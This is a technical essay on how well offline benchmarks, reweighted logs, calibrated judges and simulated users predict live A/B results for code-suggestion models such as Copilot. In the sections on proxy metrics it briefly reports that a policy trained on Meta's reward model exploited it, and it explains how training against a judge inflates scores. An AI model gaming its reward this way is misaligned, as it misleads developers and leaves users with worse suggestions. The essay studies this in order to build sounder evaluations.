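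Pseudo-Online Evaluation (POE), the main benchmark, is meant to reflect users' reactions more closely. It uses recorded situations in which an earlier model had the chance to make a suggestion. In a third of them the user accepted the suggestion, in a third the user rejected it, and in a third the model suggested nothing. The model being tested responds to the same situations. A language-model judge assesses each response, taking into account the earlier suggestion and whether the user accepted it, and the engineers summarise the verdicts as rates of acceptance, rejection and silence.

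This adds more to an ordinary judge when the new suggestion is similar to the old one. Suppose a user rejected a proposal to rename a variable. If the candidate proposes the same name, the rejection is good evidence that the user wouldn't want it. If the candidate instead fixes a bug two lines further down, the judge's score is a guess, because no user has reacted to that suggestion.

The engineers chose equal thirds for POE, whereas in real use people accept a minority of suggestions and ignore most of the rest. So a POE acceptance rate of 34% doesn't mean that users will accept 34% of the suggestions they see, though it can help to compare two candidates.

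The engineers pay most attention to two ratios. One is the POE acceptance rate divided by the POE rejection rate. The other measures whether the candidate stays silent at the right moments. It is the share of previously rejected suggestions that the candidate drops, showing nothing instead, divided by the share of previously accepted suggestions that it drops. A model that dropped suggestions at random would score 1. The model from the project's first phase scored 1.59 before reinforcement learning and 2.23 afterwards. At 2.23, a model that dropped 20% of the suggestions users had accepted would drop about 45% of those they had rejected.

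### Twenty candidates on live users

In the project's first phase, the engineers merged Copilot's models for nearby and distant edits. In the second, they added code completion. They A/B tested 24 candidates and ran 20 of the tests to the end. For each offline measure, they checked whether candidates that scored higher had also done better with users.

The table gives rank correlations between offline scores and live results. A value of 1 means both put the candidates in the same order, −1 means they put them in opposite orders, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. Each value is based on 8 to 10 experiments. Where a cell has two values, the first is for text users kept after 30 seconds and the second is for text they kept after five minutes.

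| Offline measure | Live result per user | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| POE acceptances per rejection | Retained characters | 0.06, 0.10 | −0.55, −0.24 |
| POE rejection rate | Dismissed suggestions | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| POE accepted suggestions replaced by silence | Retained characters | 0.35, 0.41 | −0.26, −0.10 |
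| Simulation Tests total | Shown suggestions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulation Tests total | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests total | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Simulation Tests total | Ignored suggestions | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, several missing lines | Retained characters | 0.07, 0.22 | 0.30, 0.36 |
| Output View Kind, responses with no edit | Retained characters | 0.24, 0.28 | −0.31, −0.19 |
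| 19-case check | Shown suggestions | too few data | 0.11 |
| 19-case check | Accepted suggestions | too few data | 0.07 |
| 19-case check | Retained characters | too few data | 0.13, 0.06 |

POE is the most promising of the five. Candidates with fewer judge rejections relative to acceptances tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases.

Candidates with a higher total on Simulation Tests had more dismissals, the opposite of what a useful score would predict. This correlation, 0.84, is the strongest in the table. It probably arises because the total rewards a model for speaking when a suggestion is welcome but doesn't penalize it for speaking at other times. Candidates with high totals also showed more suggestions, which gave users more to dismiss. A developer who ranked candidates by this total alone would tend to pick the ones that interrupt most.

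No measure was shown to predict acceptance well. The published results compare acceptance with only two measures, the Simulation Tests total and the 19-case check, and all three correlations are 0.25 or less. They leave out the most obvious comparison, between POE's acceptance rate and the number of suggestions users accepted.

Retained text was no easier to predict. Augmented HumanEval correlated weakly but positively with it in both phases. The correlations for the measures of silence and for POE's ratio of acceptances to rejections changed sign between phases. In the second phase, candidates with a better ratio tended to have less retained text.

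That last result is possible because the ratio of acceptances to rejections doesn't measure volume. Suppose one candidate earns 40 acceptances and 20 rejections in 100 situations, and a more cautious one earns 24 and 8. The cautious candidate has the better ratio, 3 to 1 rather than 2 to 1, and should annoy people less, but it also gives them far fewer suggestions to keep. That caution would have been a problem in the second phase, when the new model had to take over the work of Copilot's separate completion model.

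### How much weight the dismissal result can bear

The engineers estimated the uncertainty by drawing 5,000 random samples of the experiments, with repeats allowed, and recalculating each correlation for each sample. The 95% interval for the correlation between POE's ratio and dismissals runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to +0.34 in the second. The first interval ranges from an almost perfect correlation to almost none, and the second includes positive values, which would mean that a better ratio goes with more dismissals.

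The first interval excludes zero, but it isn't adjusted for the number of other correlations the engineers looked at. The table contains 32 correlations, and if none of the relations were real, one or two would still look significant at the 5% level. A rank correlation tested by itself has to reach about 0.65 to be significant with ten experiments, and about 0.74 with eight. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 32 is significant.

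Agreement between the phases adds little evidence. Of the 14 pairings with values for both phases, counting the two retention times separately, eight keep the same sign. We would expect seven if the signs were random.

The timing of POE's creation is another reason to discount the first phase. The engineers built POE partly because some early candidates had too many dismissals. At least three of the first-phase data points must come from those candidates or others that predate POE. A benchmark designed in response to a problem should detect that problem in the models that had it. The correlation is weaker in the second phase, which is the fairer test.

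*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* therefore presents the results as hypotheses about particular outcomes, not as a validated ranking. Nobody used the scores to predict the results of new experiments. The calculations treat the experiments as independent, although many candidates descend from the same earlier checkpoints. They also ran at different times, with different users and sometimes different editor settings. POE may help to anticipate dismissals, and this hypothesis could be tested on the next set of candidates, but the data don't support a rule such as "release the candidate with the best POE score".

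The true correlations could be stronger than the table suggests. Later candidates reached an A/B test only after doing well offline, so their offline scores varied little. If the correlation across all checkpoints were 0.7 and screening halved the spread of scores, the correlation among the candidates that passed would be about 0.44. The live results are also noisy, with margins of error for dismissals of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. If half of the variance between candidates' live results were noise, a true correlation of −0.7 would be measured as about −0.5. The engineers also left out the four experiments they stopped early, most because users were clearly worse off, and those might have been the most informative cases.

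POE may become less reliable because candidates are now trained to score well with a judge tuned on the benchmark's own cases. Meta's model of heart reactions also agreed closely with live results, but a policy trained on that model still exploited it.

### Predicting whether an update will help

In the second phase, good offline results were a poor guide to how much text users kept. All ten candidates went through the offline screening, and at least five of them then had a statistically significant fall in the characters users kept after five minutes. The screening may still have been worthwhile, but the engineers didn't try the rejected checkpoints on users, so nobody knows how much worse those would have done.

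The offline and live results differed partly because the tests used different baselines. Offline, the engineers compared the final model with the editing model from the first phase. The final model's success rate on problems with several missing lines was 82.3%, up from 75.9% for the older model, and it matched or beat the older model on every Simulation Tests score. The live test compared the final model by itself with the editing model and the separate completion model together. Users kept 13% less text after 30 seconds with the final model, but the completion model had been supplying many of the suggestions that people kept.

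The figures for ghost text differ for the same reason. Ghost text rose from 47% of the older model's suggestions to 73% of the new one's in the offline test, but in live use, with the editor changes in place, users saw 12% less of it than before. These figures can both be right because the older model had never been the main source of ghost text. An offline test can predict the direction of a change only if it compares the new version with everything it will replace.

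The editor can also reverse the direction of a live result, as it may have done for dismissals of the final model. The model had the same weights and offline scores with and without the editor changes, so no benchmark of the model alone could have predicted both live results.

Developers can avoid some of this by testing the whole product. *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) describes JetBrains test software that starts the editor automatically, asks for completions at fixed positions in real files, and compares them with the code that is actually there. The suggestions pass through the same caching and filtering as they would for a user. Developers could use a test like this to discover that a new filter hides half of the good completions, but not that people are tired of seeing the same suggestion twice.

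For JetBrains' control models, offline tests predicted the direction of the effect correctly but its size less accurately. Cases like these can't show how often offline tests are right, since developers may be more likely to describe the surprising ones. A better record would contain every prediction, made before any user saw the new version, and its result. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) proposes such a record for conversational assistants. It pairs the predicted change in engagement for each candidate with the measured one, and the developer fixes the prediction method before the experiment begins. The paper reports that its evaluator beat the strongest of five others in use by 25.7 points on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. That suggests offline evaluators differ a great deal in quality, although engagement with a chatbot may be easier or harder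 to predict than acceptance of code.

Cursor relies on offline tests more than Microsoft does because it updates Composer too often to run a long experiment on each version. Successive versions probably differ only slightly, which makes it especially hard to predict whether a new one will be better or worse. CursorBench can catch a clear loss of ability, but Jain's account of regressions on live traffic suggests that a version can pass the offline tests and still be worse for users.

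## How can an offline test of acceptance be built and checked?

A log of user reactions covers only what the old model showed. It doesn't record whether a user would have accepted a suggestion when the model made none, or how a user who was shown a loop would have reacted to a library call. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) calls such feedback partial because it contains the reward for the chosen action but not for the alternatives. A new model makes different choices, so an offline test needs a way to supply the missing reactions.

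### Reweighting recorded reactions

The standard statistical method is *inverse propensity weighting*. A recorded reaction counts for more if the new policy would produce that output more often than the old one did, and for less if it would produce it less often. Over n recorded requests, the estimated average reward of the new policy is

(1/n) · Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] · Rᵢ

Each output entered the log with probability π_old. Multiplying by the ratio π_new/π_old replaces that probability with π_new, so the estimate is right on average and doesn't require a theory of how users decide.

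Suppose the old policy had a 50% chance of showing its suggestion on each of 1,000 requests. It showed 500 suggestions, of which users accepted 150 and rejected 350. With rewards of 0.75 for acceptance, −0.25 for rejection and 0 for showing nothing, its average reward was (150 × 0.75 − 350 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.025 per request. The new policy would show the same suggestions 80% of the time, so each acceptance or rejection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Requests with no suggestion still add 0, so the new policy's estimated reward is 1.6 × 0.025 = 0.04 per request. With only 1,000 requests, the margin of error is about 0.033.

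The result depends heavily on the coin. If the old policy had instead picked the 500 suggestions it thought most likely to succeed, the log could show the same reactions, but the new policy would have to add 300 suggestions from the half that the old one withheld. If users accept 20% of those, each loses 0.05 on average, and the reward falls to 0.01 instead of rising to 0.04.

A usable log therefore has to record the situation, the output, the reaction and the probability with which the old policy chose that output. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025) list these four items in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* and warn that estimates do badly when the recorded probabilities are poor. The old policy also has to act with some randomness, which a developer can add easily. If the editor shows a random 2% of the suggestions it would normally withhold, 100,000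 such suggestions yield 2,000 reactions. That is enough to measure a 20% acceptance rate to within 1.8 points and so establish that it is below a 25% threshold. JetBrains instead switches off its control models to collect unbiased data.

Weighting works best when the policy chooses among a few options. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the policy chose a tool and a style for each reply, and at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. Even so, the paper evaluates single turns and does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. Deciding whether to show a given code suggestion is a similar choice, but deciding what the suggestion should say involves far more options.

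### Why the weights fail for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, so the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives each token just 1.05 times the probability the old one did, the ratio over 100 tokens is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and the reaction to that output would count as much as 130 reactions to outputs with a ratio of 1.

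Measured ratios can be far larger. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares how a model answers competition mathematics problems before and after it receives feedback. The log ratio averaged 0.13 per token, a factor of about 1.14, but 142 per answer, a factor of about 10⁶². The paper concludes that weighting whole answers is infeasible.

Developers can shrink extreme weights, but this adds some bias. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1; a power of one half turns 130 into about 11. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each step without using the weights of earlier steps, and keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10. Both methods pull the estimate towards the old policy's results,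 which is a problem when the test is meant to measure how the new policy differs.

Adjusting the weights can't show how users would react to outputs that are missing from the log. Suppose the new model puts an explanatory comment before the code in 60% of its suggestions, while the old model did so once in 10,000. A log of 5,000 of the old model's suggestions probably has no example. The logged suggestions then all get about the same weight, so the sample seems adequate, but the estimate covers only the 40% of the new model's suggestions that don't start with such a comment.

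Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into this problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They compared 13 ways of estimating the quality of five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and used GPT-5's scores as the truth. The usual check on weights is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted reactions that would be as informative. They stabilised the weights until this exceeded 80% of the log's size and expected the method to work, but it ordered pairs of policies correctly 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A standard version without their stabilisation was right 38% of the time.

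They attribute the failure to poor coverage, meaning that too few logged responses were typical of the new policy. They counted a response as typical if its per-token surprisal under the new policy was at or below the 90th percentile for that policy's own responses. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the log was typical. They advise against relying on logged reactions alone when that share is below 70%, and only near-copies of the old policy reached 70%.

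Successive versions of a live-trained model may be similar enough for this method. If their probabilities differ by a ratio of 1.001 per token, the ratio over 100 tokens is only 1.11. Both versions are evaluated on the same recorded reactions, so most of the chance variation cancels. If acceptance is 30% and the weights vary by about 10% around 1, roughly 120 reactions could in principle reveal a one-percentage-point change, whereas a comparison between two separate groups of users would need about 17,000 reactions from each group. But the probabilities have to be accurate. When Landesberg and Narayan evaluated a clone of the old policy, the effective sample size was 26% instead of the expected 100%, because recomputing the probabilities afterwards was unreliable. Errors that large would raise the number of reactions needed from 120 to more than 30,000. A developer using this method should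 therefore store each probability when the model generates the output.

### What the substitutes assume

Most offline tests of generated code run the new model and estimate, without weighting, how users would react to its output. Each method depends on a different assumption.

| Method | What has to be true | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded sessions | The developer's recorded next edit is what they wanted | A suggestion would have reminded them of an edit they forgot |
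| A judge calibrated on recorded reactions | A given score means the same chance of acceptance for the new model as for the old | The new model has a style that the judge overrates |
| A learned predictor of acceptance | The new model's suggestions, and the sessions they appear in, resemble those in the training data | Users see fewer suggestions and behave differently |
| Simulated users | The simulator reacts as people would | The simulator forgives mistakes that annoy people |

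Replay is most reliable for measurements that don't depend on the user. Copilot's simulator rebuilds the workspace from a recording and can generate a new prompt when the prompt format changes, so old recordings stay usable. Microsoft's engineers also used 4,792 recorded situations to time different versions of the guess that the editor supplies at the start of a response. With 16 simulated clients sending requests at once, the average delay was 693 milliseconds with the older guess and 577 with the new one, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. The older guess was also about 11% slower for live users, although that test used a later model. A recording can't show whether the developer would have accepted a new suggestion, because the developer never saw it.

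A judge's score must be converted before it can stand in for users' judgements. Landesberg and Narayan collect trusted labels for a small sample, then fit a curve that never slopes downwards to convert each score into an expected label. The curve can also account for response length. Across the settings they tested, this method ordered pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time. Without the conversion, the 95% confidence intervals around the judge's average scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

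The curve comes from the old policy's outputs, so the researchers check it again on each new policy. They gather a few trusted labels for the new outputs and test whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. Four of their five policies were meant to answer properly, and the fifth was deliberately unhelpful. The fifth policy's labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions, so the check failed and the method did not report a level for it.

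If users have accepted 30% of code suggestions with a score of 0.8, but accept only 22% of a wordier model's suggestions with that score, about 110 reactions to the new model would reveal the gap. Those reactions have to come from users, so the check requires a small live release. In the experiment, GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels on demand. The 94% therefore measures how well a calibrated judge can match a stronger model. How well the judge would match users' decisions to accept suggestions is unknown.

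Learned predictors estimate acceptance from past behaviour, without a judge. De Moor and colleagues couldn't test theirs offline with their main live metric, the share of all code that comes from completion, because the total amount of code a person writes depends on which completions appear. They instead counted only the characters that accepted completions would have inserted. Hiding completions can't raise that count, so the count measures the accepted code a filter loses but not the benefit of fewer interruptions.

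### Simulated users compared with people

Simulated users could be more useful than the other methods because they can respond to anything the new model does and then continue the session. Until recently, researchers had largely not tested whether simulated users respond as people do. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between the two as still scarce.

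Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The people replaced the simulated customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and retail customers played by a language model. The agent stayed the same. The comparison uses six scales from 0 to 100. For each kind of behaviour, the score is twice the smaller of the people's rate and the simulator's rate, divided by the sum of the two and multiplied by 100. If people ask for clarification in 10% of turns and a simulator does so in 5%, the simulator scores 67.

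The table shows two of the simulators. The first column compares groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic ceiling.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
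| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall. The simulators were generally too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Stronger models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family. The four models built to imitate people or users scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

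The ratings matter most here, because a person who accepts or rejects an edit is also rating it. A simulator that overestimated every model's acceptance rate by the same amount would still rank the models correctly. But suppose people accept 30% of model A's suggestions and 28% of model B's, and the simulator overestimates A's rate by 10 points and B's by 15 because B's comments sound confident. It would then wrongly rank B above A, by 43% to 40%.

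The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* changed only the model playing the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, and the agent's success rate moved by nearly nine points. The paper also grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and American users in each group. The average gap was 15.1 points. A developer could not use a simulator with errors that large to detect a one-point difference between two checkpoints unless the errors affected both checkpoints alike.

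Both studies are limited as evidence about code because neither involved programmers glancing at a suggestion for half a second, which may be easier or harder to simulate than a conversation. The people in τ-bench were also paid to act out a customer's problem. They had less reason to be frustrated than someone with a cancelled flight, so real customers might differ from simulators even more. Later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks.

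### Testing a proxy on past experiments

Whichever method a developer chooses, the offline score is a proxy for the live result, and past A/B tests can show how good a proxy it is. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked out how to do this for short-term metrics that stand in for a slow, long-term one. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured change and the true change in the long-term outcome. This equals

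true correlation / √(1 + noise / signal)

The true correlation is the correlation between the two real effects, without measurement error. Signal is the variance of the proxy's real effect across experiments, and noise is the variance of the error in measuring it. If the true correlation is 0.8 and noise equals signal, the measured correlation is 0.57. Measuring the proxy on four times as much data raises it to 0.72.

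The best proxy can therefore depend on the size of the experiment. The team had 307 A/B tests from a recommendation service and three candidate metrics. One metric rarely disagreed with the long-term outcome when both moved clearly, but it moved clearly in only 6% of tests. Another disagreed more often but moved clearly in 37%. On tests held out from the fitting, the first metric had a quality of 0.17 and the second 0.26. A mixture that gave the first metric more weight in larger experiments reached 0.30.

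Even 0.30 is modest for a service with hundreds of very large tests. If effects follow a bell curve and average zero, the chance that the proxy and the real outcome move in the same direction is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the quality. At 0.30 the chance is 60%, at 0.6 it is 70%, and it doesn't reach 90% until the quality is about 0.95. Many of the mistakes will concern tiny effects that hardly matter. Still, a correlation that sounds respectable can leave a developer wrong about the direction of nearly a third of updates.

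Short-term and long-term metrics in a single A/B test come from the same users, so the same chance variation affects both. Tripuraneni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 in the noise of many of their metrics. In their artificial example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but shared noise raises the apparent correlation to 0.53. They fit a statistical model to separate the true effects from the noise. An offline score comes from different cases, so its errors shouldn't be correlated with those of the live test. Noise then makes the two look less related than they are, as it may have done for Copilot's benchmarks.

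### How many experiments are enough?

The number of experiments is a harder limit. With 20 experiments, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.82, so the proxy could barely work or work very well. With ten, about the number in each phase of the Copilot project, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side of 0.6 takes about 160 experiments. These figures assume that the experiments are independent, which Copilot's were not.

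Trying many pairings of an offline score with a live result, as Copilot's engineers did, also makes it likely that some will agree by chance. To guard against this, a team can choose one pairing before the next round of experiments and test it only on that round's results. Copilot's pairing of Pseudo-Online Evaluation with dismissals is an obvious candidate.

Larger A/B tests reduce the noise in each live result but use up traffic that could go to other candidates. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) addresses this trade-off by basing each decision on a mixture of the proxy and the real outcome, and using past experiments to learn how much the proxy can be trusted. The developer should run more, smaller experiments if the proxy is excellent and large ones would take a lot of traffic from other candidates, but fewer, larger ones if the proxy is poor. A team with only a couple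 of dozen experiments can't estimate the proxy's quality well, so moderately large tests seem safer.

### Why a good proxy wears out

All of this assumes that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption and warn that their method may fail where conditions change a lot. Using the proxy can itself change those conditions.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest offline score tends to overstate its quality, even if no model has trained on the proxy. Suppose the scores of 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of two points, and half of their variance is due to chance. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above average, but its real advantage will be about 1.9. It is still the best guess, but it would be a mistake to report its advantage as 3.7 or to assume that the best of 200 checkpoints must be much better than the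 best of 20.

Training on the score is worse, because a proxy can agree closely with live results across ordinary models and still fail once it becomes the target, as happened with Meta's model of heart reactions. A proxy therefore has to be checked again on candidates trained under the current reward.

Copilot's development included this kind of loop. Microsoft's engineers tuned the main judge's instructions on the cases in Pseudo-Online Evaluation, then used the same cases to score checkpoints trained against that judge. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that the benchmark's results may therefore not be independent of the judge's development.

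Suppose that in 100 of the recorded cases, users rejected good multi-line edits because the side-by-side display covered the code they were reading. Under its new instructions, the judge would tend to fail such edits, so the policy would learn to avoid making them and would score better on the benchmark as a result. The reward, the benchmark and the recorded reactions would all agree, but users would get fewer useful edits.

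The leak is probably smaller than it would be if the policy had trained on the cases directly. The paper's breakdown of its training data doesn't list them, and a page of written instructions can't hold thousands of outcomes. Some of Copilot's other measures are also outside the loop, including the A/B tests and the gap-filling test, which runs unit tests instead of using a judge. The engineers could easily measure the leak by tuning the judge on half of the cases and comparing its improvement on the two halves. If wrongly failed suggestions fell by 8% in the half used for tuning and by 3% in the other, most of the gain in the first half would come from fitting those particular cases.

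### Keeping the data apart

The simplest protection is to divide recorded reactions into three sets. The first supplies or calibrates the reward, the second is used to choose between checkpoints, and the third tests the chosen checkpoint. The third set stays useful as a test only while nobody uses it to make choices. If a developer sees a disappointing result and picks a different checkpoint, the third set has been used for selection, and the newly chosen checkpoint needs a new test set.

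All cases from the same user or project should go in the same set. One afternoon's work can produce dozens of nearly identical cases, and a random split can put some in the reward set and others in the final test, which then measures memorization. De Moor and colleagues split one of their datasets by user, training on 126 users and testing on 98 others.

A company that trains on live reactions has trouble keeping test cases out of training, because every reaction can become a reward within hours. It could exclude the reactions of a random 5% of users from training, losing about a twentieth of its training signal. These users would still use the current model, so their reactions would provide a continuous supply of recent test cases that had no influence on the reward. Recent cases matter because an old log contains an old model's suggestions.

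A developer also needs to know how often the offline test rejects models that users would accept. Results from candidates that passed can't show this, and Copilot's engineers never tried the rejected ones on users. A developer should therefore occasionally run an A/B test of a rejected candidate, chosen at random from those that failed on their scores, excluding any that break code or carry a security risk. The test can go to a small group of users, with a rule for stopping early if they are clearly worse off. One test is weak evidence, but the results accumulate. If ten rejected candidates are tested and none is good enough to release, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of such candidates are good enough. If three or four of the ten are good enough, the offline test is keeping real improvements out of the product, and the developer should study those cases first when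 repairing it.
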